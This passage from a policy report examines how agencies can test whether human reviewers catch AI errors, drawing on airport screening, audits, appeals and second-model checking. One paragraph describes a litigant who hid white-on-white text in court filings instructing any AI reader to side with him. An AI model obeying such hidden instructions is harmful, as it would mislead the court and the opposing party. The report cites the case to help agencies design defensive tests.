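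Institutions should also check what evidence officers can reach. In another case Hopkins describes, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. Reading the original document more closely would not have exposed the forgery. For the benefits officer, the institution should check whether there is time to call the employer.

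Officers also need to see the same input the system receives. One litigant put white text on a white background in his court filings, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court was not using AI to decide the case, but a human reviewer would have seen only blank space. An agency whose system reads uploaded documents could include a file like this among its seeds.

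### Set the pass mark before seeing the results

The agency should set its pass mark beforehand and name the person who will halt deployment if officers fall short of it, because a manager who has already bought the system can usually find a reason to accept a detection rate of 60%. US federal agencies must already discontinue a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, but those practices do not specify a detection rate.

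An agency can base the pass mark on the number of errors made under the old process. If officers working without AI wrongly stop 900 payments a year, and the AI system would wrongly recommend 3,000 stops, reviewers must catch at least 70% of those wrong recommendations to leave claimants no worse off. The agency also needs to limit how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, because those mistakes let overpayments continue.

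The agency must then decide how sure it wants to be that an office's true detection rate is above 70%. If it requires the whole 95% interval to lie above 70%, officers have to catch at least 42 of the 50 seeds. This strict mark protects claimants, but with so few seeds it will fail many good offices. An office whose true detection rate is 80% would pass only about three times in ten. With 200 seeds, the pass mark would be 153, and the same office would pass about nine times in ten.

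### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards that the threat was fake. The US Transportation Security Administration requires its airport directors to monitor the results monthly and retrain screeners who score below a target, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016). At many airports under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

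The method addresses a known weakness in human attention. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a research review, reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They also decide more quickly that nothing is there.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, extra trials that always contained a target raised detection of the other targets from 68.7% to 74.4%. But in another experiment, a letter that never appeared in the extra trials was no easier to find. Eye tracking suggested that the extra trials drew students' attention towards shapes like those they had been shown most often. Becker and colleagues also cite field research in which airports that adopted threat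 images detected more threats than airports that had not.

Seeding can therefore improve the attention it is meant to measure. This helps claimants while the seeding continues, but the detection rate may fall when it stops, and officers may get better only at spotting the kinds of error the agency plants. Spreading the seeds out reduces the distortion. Adding 50 seeds to a month's work would raise the share of wrong recommendations that officers see from 10% to about 12%, whereas adding them to 500 cases would raise it to 18%. The students were searching for letters, not reviewing benefit claims, so the size of the effect in an office is unknown.

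Artificial errors can also be too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 threat images and judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle or in a place where no terrorist would hide it. The proportion was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside a bag.

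Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the false threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this figure probably overstates the share of real threats the screeners would catch. The scores are useful for comparing screeners, though, because those who do better on threat images also do better on a separate certification test. An agency should likewise trust a fall in its detection rate from one year to the next more than the rate itself.

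Even TSA, a large security agency, struggled to keep the test running. When some US airports got new X-ray machines, software problems led TSA to turn off the false threats for an extended period. Nearly 14% of airports reported no results in fiscal year 2013, and TSA had no process for checking that all of them had reported. In a separate review, GAO found that TSA had assessed some body scanners without including how well operators resolved the alarms. An agency that tests only its AI model's accuracy makes a similar mistake, because it leaves out the people who review the model's output.

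### How the test compares with two oversight frameworks

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of oversight. A person can take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The capacity test mainly measures the second. To measure the third, an agency would also have to test its officers and the AI separately.

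Gaube and colleagues' template asks an organisation to document who oversees the system, what signals they receive, how they decide and how they can intervene. When they tried it on an AI system for scoring job interviews, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Testing the pair with deliberately planted errors would show that they were missing mistakes, but not why. However, the template sets no sample size or pass mark, and in the hiring example the overseers decide for themselves when to intervene. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that compliance criteria are hard to make testable.

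The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how much operators depend on the system, when and how they see its output, whether they have the interface and time they need to intervene, and whether their workplace encourages them to challenge the system. It also suggests "awareness checkpoints", such as simulated anomalies, and gives the example of simulated threat images in airport screening. It calls for standard metrics but doesn't say what score is good enough.

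| Approach | What it would measure | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity test | Hours needed and available, share of seeded errors caught, wrong rejections, whether a reversal takes effect | Whether the seeds are realistic, how serious each error is, where to set the pass mark |
| Gaube and colleagues | Reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, supported by a documented account of roles, information and powers | How to measure the reduction and how much is enough |
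| EDPS | Operators' dependence on the system, usability, time, training and culture | Which metrics to use and what counts as failure |

An agency could use the template to design its oversight, the capacity test to measure it, and the EDPS's audit questions to find out why officers missed the seeded errors. An agency that can use only one has reason to choose the capacity test, because it is the only one that can produce a clear failure.

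### If the agency cannot run the test

A weak institution may lack the people to build seeds or check a sample. Suppose each seed takes 100 minutes to prepare, including independent decisions by two specialists. Preparing 50 seeds, checking 300 outputs and timing 100 reviews would then take about 220 hours. That is only 3% of the hypothetical agency's annual review time, but a town with three caseworkers may have no specialist available for this work.

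Testing an AI agent costs more because an error can occur at any of its many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reliable coverage is too expensive for most organisations that deploy such agents. A test seeded with known failures can still show whether reviewers catch those failures, but not whether they would catch every kind.

If an agency cannot forecast its caseload or spare an officer to time how long some files take, it should not deploy the system, because those tasks are much easier than supervising it. An agency that struggles only with the statistics should get outside help before anyone concludes that it has failed, since a small office may have excellent caseworkers but nobody who can calculate an interval.

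The best evidence on who should run the test comes from another TSA programme, in which people posing as passengers try to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Local TSA staff normally organised these tests. In 2015 a contractor repeated them at 40 airports, and GAO reports that screeners did worse than in the local tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, staff had trouble finding people screeners would not recognise.

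Outside evaluators are not always stricter than internal ones. When TSA's own staff took over screeners' annual skills tests from an outside contractor, pass rates dipped, and officials said the new evaluators allowed less flexibility. The important conditions seem to be that screeners do not recognise the test and that the tester gains nothing from a good score.

The system's provider is a poor choice to run the test because it profits if the agency passes. It does know where its product fails, so it could supply examples of real failures for someone else to use as seeded errors. A central government team or a public audit office is a better choice. Five testers working 1,500 hours a year each could run the 220-hour test at about 34 agencies a year, and at more if agencies using the same system shared seeded errors. A local official would still have to insert the errors and keep them secret.

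### When to test again

A pass applies only to the staff, workload and system that the agency tested. If one of the five reviewers leaves, the others have 12 minutes per case instead of 15. A 25% rise in volume has the same effect. The agency can redo that calculation in minutes, but it needs new seeds to find out whether a 12-minute check still works. Losing the officer who knows the payroll rules may do more damage than losing an average one, even though the time per case falls by the same amount. Hopkins points out that "human review" may still be listed in the risk register after such changes.

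A new model version needs a new test even if it is more accurate. It may make different mistakes from those officers have learned to recognise, and rarer errors are easier to miss. The amount of review needed can also change, since it differed between the two almost equally accurate systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The agency's contract should therefore require the provider to announce updates in advance. At the US airports, the false threats stopped when the new machines arrived, just when managers most needed to know how well screeners could use them.

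Between full tests, the agency could plant about four errors a week for officers to catch. That would give it roughly 200 results a year, enough to notice a large decline in the share they catch, and would keep officers expecting errors. But someone has to act on a decline. GAO reports that covert tests in 2017 still found deficiencies in screeners' performance, two years after TSA had identified problems with its own testing.

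## Which safeguards work with few reviewers?

An agency whose reviewers miss too many errors can hire more reviewers or stop using the AI system. It can also limit what the system is allowed to do, so that fewer people's money depends on an officer noticing a mistake. Outsiders such as tribunals and auditors can correct some of the agency's mistakes.

### Giving the system less to decide

The simplest safeguard is to limit the system's output. At the hypothetical agency, a cap of 22,500 recommendations a year would give the five reviewers 20 minutes to review each one. A cap requires no extra staff, but managers have to accept smaller savings.

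A cap on caseloads gives reviewers time but doesn't ensure that they use it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, each team of private environmental auditors could inspect at most 15 industrial plants a year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors still often reported that plants met pollution limits when they did not. Because the plants chose and paid them, the auditors had a reason to be lenient however much time they had. A benefits officer whose manager dislikes overrides has a similar reason to accept the AI's output.

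An agency can also use a fixed rule to block certain outputs. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the example of a robot that follows plans written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. A separate program approves a plan only if it obeys the rules of the task and reaches the goal, so the robot never carries out an invalid plan. A payment system could likewise have a rule that blocks it from treating two December wage payments from the same employer as grounds for stopping a benefit. Once written, the rule takes up no reviewer's time. But it blocks only the errors that its writers anticipated, and the agency probably wouldn't have known that it needed this rule before the first Christmas.

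### Choosing which outputs people see

If the system produces more outputs than staff can check, the agency has to choose which ones they review. In the worked example, triage caught far more errors than random sampling, but only because of the assumption that triage could find risky cases.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested how much a triage rule depends on the way a developer sets up the model. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared its labels with those of human coders. The eight configurations Yorke used differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. All eight were about equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%. A hypothetical rule that sent any output with a score below 0.99 to a reviewer would have flagged 0.9% of outputs under one configuration and 41.0% under another.

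At the invented agency, the same range would mean 1,080 to 49,200 flagged cases a year. Depending on the wording of the prompt, the reviewers could be almost idle or have more than twice the work they can do properly.

The rule was useful under Yorke's standard configuration, where it flagged 36.0% of outputs. Accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall, so the flagged group contained about two-thirds of the labels that differed from the human coders'. But when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the rule flagged almost nothing and found fewer than 3% of those labels.

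The problem may be how the procedure obtained the score, which it could take from a point before the model had reached its answer. The experiment also involved no reviewers, and the human coders' labels were not always the only reasonable ones. But an agency could easily make the same technical mistake, and its reviewers would see only that the system rarely flagged cases for review.

The agency can guard against this by also reviewing a random sample of the cases that triage does not flag. Suppose it spends a tenth of its reviewers' time, or 2,250 checks, on this sample. Reviewers who detect 70% of errors would find about 38 in the sample if the triage rule had flagged half of all errors, and about 63 if the rule were no better than chance. Someone has to analyse those results and change the rule. Claimants outside the sample benefit only if the agency fixes the causes of the errors it finds.

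### Automating only decisions that favour the applicant

An agency can let the system approve or continue payments by itself but require a person to make every decision to refuse or stop one. In the invented agency, nobody would then check the 90,000 recommendations to continue a payment. About 1,800 of those would be wrong, but software alone would not cut anyone off.

American health insurers offer the nearest real example. They often require patients to get approval before treatment, which is called prior authorisation. In June 2025 a group of insurers pledged to expand real-time approvals by 2027, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF. The pledge concerns the speed of approvals, so it does not show whether a person would examine every request that software could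 not approve.

KFF's figures give a rough idea of how much work could remain. In 2025 large insurers denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, which provides private plans mainly for older people, and 18% in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces. Staff would have to examine at least those requests, plus any that a person would approve but the software could not.

Wrong approvals can also harm claimants, who are left in debt if the agency later reclaims the money. People the system does not approve may also face more suspicion, as flagged families probably did in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal.

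This safeguard does not suit every decision. Neither outcome of a call to a child-welfare hotline is always favourable, because investigating a safe family and ignoring a child in danger both do harm. When a programme has a fixed number of places, as Jordan's Takaful does, approving one family can mean refusing another.

### No stop until someone has read the file

Delaying adverse action means continuing a payment until a person has examined the file. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it declined to require the same for disability benefits.

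This safeguard needs more staff than most, but when there are too few reviewers, the agency bears the loss instead of the claimants. The hypothetical agency's reviewers can properly check 22,500 of the 30,000 recommended stops. The other 7,500 claimants would keep their payments while they waited, though about 6,750 of them would not be entitled to the money. If each payment were £400 a month, every month of delay would cost the agency £2.7 million. That would be a strong argument for hiring the two extra reviewers it needs.

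British disability benefits show what can happen when adverse decisions come before human review. People who claim Personal Independence Payment (PIP) must return a form by a deadline, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) automatically disallows claims that miss it. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that the share of reconsiderations that changed an award spiked in July 2021, and attributes this mainly to automatic disallowances after a change in the time allowed for the form. Many of these people may simply have returned the form late, but staff still had to spend time on their claims after the refusal instead of before it.

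Scotland partly protects people whose payments it has already decided to cut. If someone challenges a decision to reduce or end a disability benefit, Short-term Assistance can make up the lost money until the challenge is over. One question in the Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review* (2026) is whether people use it. Automatically delaying the cut would also protect people who never challenge the decision.

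A delay does not help new applicants, because they have no payment to continue. It can also make review nominal if the agency rushes its officers to clear a costly backlog.

### Appeals: few people use them, and many win

In an appeals system, reviewers take a thorough second look only at the cases claimants choose to appeal because they think something is wrong.

Official figures on PIP and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* both show that few decisions are appealed, but a high share of appeals succeed. Neither source is limited to AI-assisted decisions.

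| Decisions | Share appealed | Appeals decided in the person's favour |
|---|---|---|
| PIP, initial decisions, 2021–2025 | 7% of all decisions | 65% of those decided at a hearing |
| PIP, reviews of existing awards, 2021–2025 | 4% of all reviews | 80% of those decided at a hearing |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% of denials | 80.7%, wholly or partly |

The PIP percentages include decisions that gave people what they wanted, so they understate how often disappointed claimants appeal. Tribunal hearings overturned only 3% of the 3.6 million initial decisions. In Medicare Advantage, only 11.5% of denials were appealed, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed about 9% of all denials.

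Appeals succeed far too often for an agency to treat a lack of appeals as proof that its decisions are right. This doesn't mean that 80% of the unchallenged denials were also mistakes, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A reversal may also result from a document that was missing the first time.

PIP claimants must usually ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal. About 20% of initial decisions led to a request, and 16% of completed reconsiderations changed the award. The median reconsideration of a new claim took 43 days in April 2026. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (2026) describes this stage as a filter that can reduce the number of cases reaching tribunals. It can do so by correcting mistakes early or by exhausting claimants who would have won their appeals.

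Tribunals also have limited capacity. About 99,000 British benefit appeals were waiting at the end of 2025, 25% more than a year earlier, according to *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall*, from the advice website Benefits and Work. The Institute for Fiscal Studies attributes more than half of the growth in immigration and special educational needs appeals since 2021 to a rise in initial applications. An AI system that lets an agency decide more cases could therefore lengthen the appeal queue even if its error rate stayed the same.

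A right of appeal also depends on what the claimant can find out. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) treats contesting an algorithmic decision as a series of stages, where failure at any stage blocks the challenge. A person needs an explanation, access to the evidence, clear standards, somewhere to bring the case and an effective remedy.

The agency can remove some of the effort by forwarding cases automatically. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer without a further request from the patient. These insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces, which have no automatic external review. According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers look more closely when their decisions may face independent review. The three markets differ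 in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Groups can sometimes correct an error for everyone at once. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Idaho over a tool that set budgets for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports that a 2017 settlement required the state to replace the tool and improve appeal rights. A lawsuit like this takes almost no reviewer time, but it needs lawyers, and people can lose money for years before it ends.

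### Public registers

A public register of the systems an agency uses costs little to maintain and gives lawyers and journalists a place to start investigating. British transparency records must name an accountable role, though not a person, and describe how people review the tool's output. Yorke notes that the template lets agencies leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models. The EU's AI Act also provides for a public database, with exceptions.

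Requiring institutions to publish figures can be less useful than hoped, as a new reporting rule for American insurers shows. Insurers had to post their approval and appeal figures by 31 March 2026, but KFF found the figures difficult to locate and compare. Most insurers did not use the government's optional template. The rule also required percentages but not counts, so an insurer could report that 0% of appeals succeeded without saying whether anyone had appealed.

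A register entry would be just as uninformative if it contained only the statement "a human reviews every recommendation". The invented agency could instead publish its totals of 120,000 recommendations and 7,500 reviewer hours, so that readers could work out that officers had less than four minutes for each recommendation. The register would still protect people only if someone read it and acted on it.

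### Random audits from outside

Random audits can influence offices that auditors never visit, because staff in every office know they could be audited next. Three studies have measured the effects of outside audits on road building, local government and pollution, but none of them tested AI.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. Olken chose 283 of them at random, by subdistrict, and told them before construction that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. The others kept the usual audit chance of about 4%. After the villages built the roads, engineers dug out samples to estimate the materials used, and the team collected local prices and asked villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what each village claimed to have spent.

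Making an audit certain cut the share of spending that went missing from roughly 28% to just under 20%. This was enough to make the audits cost-effective, according to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*. Money still disappeared, perhaps because the auditors mostly found procedural faults instead of proof of theft. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, so one kind of corruption may have partly replaced another.

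Olken also tried having villagers monitor the projects. Some villages received invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, which raised attendance by about 40%. Others received both invitations and anonymous comment forms. On average, neither approach significantly reduced missing spending. The invitations did reduce missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but not missing materials. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) found that participation had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. Appeals may have a similar limit, since claimants watch their own payments but have little reason to watch an agency's detection rate.

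Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries since 2003 to choose municipalities for audits of federal money. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 of them, some more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared municipalities facing their first audit with those that had been audited before. Because a lottery chose both groups, the difference between them should reflect the earlier audit.

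Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities with a past audit. This relative reduction is much smaller than the one Olken found, which was nearly 30% of the missing money. A past audit also made later legal action 20% more likely, and in the researchers' model, the legal costs that politicians expected account for 72% of the fall in corruption. In municipalities with local media, corruption fell by 7.5% when an additional neighbour was audited.

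But the Brazilian audits did not reduce mismanagement. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied bureaucrats instead of politicians. The only improvement they found was a short-run one in managerial practices, which lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities.

Gujarat's problem was with the auditors themselves. Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private auditor. In the existing system, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For half the plants, chosen at random, the experiment made four changes:

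- it assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- it paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund;
- an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning;
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants in the experiment than at their other plants, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

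To audit human review of AI, auditors would need an independent way to find the truth, as the engineers had when they dug up the roads. The auditors could recheck files, or plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

The people being audited must also be able to improve. A village official can stop stealing, but an officer whose caseload allows less than four minutes per file cannot decide to take 20. The findings therefore have to reach whoever sets the caseload, with consequences if nothing changes. The Brazilian result on mismanagement is a warning, because an agency with too few reviewers is more like a badly run municipality than a corrupt one.

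Finally, offices have to believe that the auditors will come. If five inspectors needed more than four years to visit 200 agencies, each agency would have just over a 20% chance of a visit each year. That is close to the rate of repeat checks in Gujarat, whereas Olken's villages were certain to be audited.

### Sharing reviewers between small bodies

A town with three caseworkers could join its neighbours in paying for a shared review team. Suppose ten towns each have one reviewer, who receives an average of nine cases a day and can handle an average of ten. Under the simple queue formula, a case takes an average of one day, including the wait. If the ten reviewers share a single queue, the average falls to about a sixth of a day, because reviewers in quiet towns can take cases from busy ones. The team could also afford a specialist to look for patterns across the ten towns.

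There is little direct evidence on review teams shared between institutions. Brazil's auditors are a rough parallel, since the central government sends 10 to 15 of them to a municipality for one or two weeks instead of expecting each municipality to employ its own. They are well paid and do not work for the mayor whose accounts they inspect. But they examine past spending, whereas a review team would have to give its decision before a payment stopped.

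Sharing a review team does not help if every town is busy at the same time, as all ten would be after an early January payroll. The reviewers may also know less about local employers and families than the towns' own caseworkers. Each town would also have to give the team the power to change its decisions, or the team could only offer advice that a local manager could ignore.

### A second AI system as the checker

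*The red flag for AI?* proposes that a different AI model could do much of the checking. A second model could read all 120,000 of the invented agency's files without using any reviewer time. How much protection it adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first model.

A second model catches some errors that the first would miss. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 works (software, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a leading model from another company raised this to 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. Two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its difference from the original. A cheaper outside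 model was no better than the original.

AI models often agree on the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even with models from other companies. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder for another model to catch.

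Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. For Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. Kohli estimated how many independent votes they were worth:

*effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)*

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

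Choosing models from different families seems the natural remedy, but it may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

*share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

*p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 30% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 9% of them. This share rises to about 14.5% with a correlation of 0.26 and about 16.6% with a correlation of 0.36.

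Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. With that method, the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (9.8%). With another method, it was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%). Each model's accuracy mattered more than who had made it.

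An agency can find some shared errors with little effort by asking each model whether a claim is true and then whether its opposite is true. If both models answer yes to "the claimant declared too little" and to "the claimant did not declare too little", a reviewer can tell that both have made a mistake without knowing the right answer. But this check would miss errors that both models make consistently, as they would if neither had learned the rule on early pay.

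People also have to validate the checker on cases with known answers. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this for each pair of model and checker, because checkers overrated models less accurate than themselves. Kohli cites a proof that a checker no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human-checked cases needed to measure that model's accuracy. An agency that would otherwise check 300 cases by hand would still have to check at least 150.

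A second model is probably most useful for triage. Suppose it disputes half of the invented agency's 4,800 errors and 10% of the correct recommendations. Checking the 13,920 disputed cases would take officers 4,640 of their 7,500 hours. They could spend the remaining hours checking a random sample of the cases where the models agreed, because any errors the models share would be among those cases.

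### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks each safeguard from 1 (best) to 3. The ranks are judgements, and many are tied because the evidence does not support a finer order. "Staff needed" refers to people at the agency itself, and "direct evidence" to measurements of the safeguard in any setting, with or without AI.

| Safeguard | Staff needed | Speed of protection | Strength of direct evidence |
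|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting use or volume | 1: matches the staff available | 1: before any harm | 3: few measurements |
| Random external audits | 1: auditors work elsewhere | 3: months or years | 1: three strong studies, none on AI |
| Automating only favourable decisions | 2: people make every refusal | 1: before any harm | 3: mainly a pledge by insurers |
| Sampled review with triage | 2: can fit a fixed team | 2: immediate only for checked cases | 2: one test of triage, without reviewers |
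| Second AI system as checker | 2: people handle disputes and validation | 2: immediate, but misses shared errors | 2: several experiments, none in an agency |
| Public register | 1: an entry to maintain | 3: only after outsiders act | 3: problems with similar published data |
| Shared review team | 2: towns pool their reviewers | 2: depends on the queue | 3: only a rough parallel |
| Delaying adverse action | 3: someone examines every stop | 1: before any harm | 3: indirect figures from Britain |
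| Notice and appeal | 3: a full second look at each case | 3: weeks or months after the decision | 2: extensive official data, not specific to AI |
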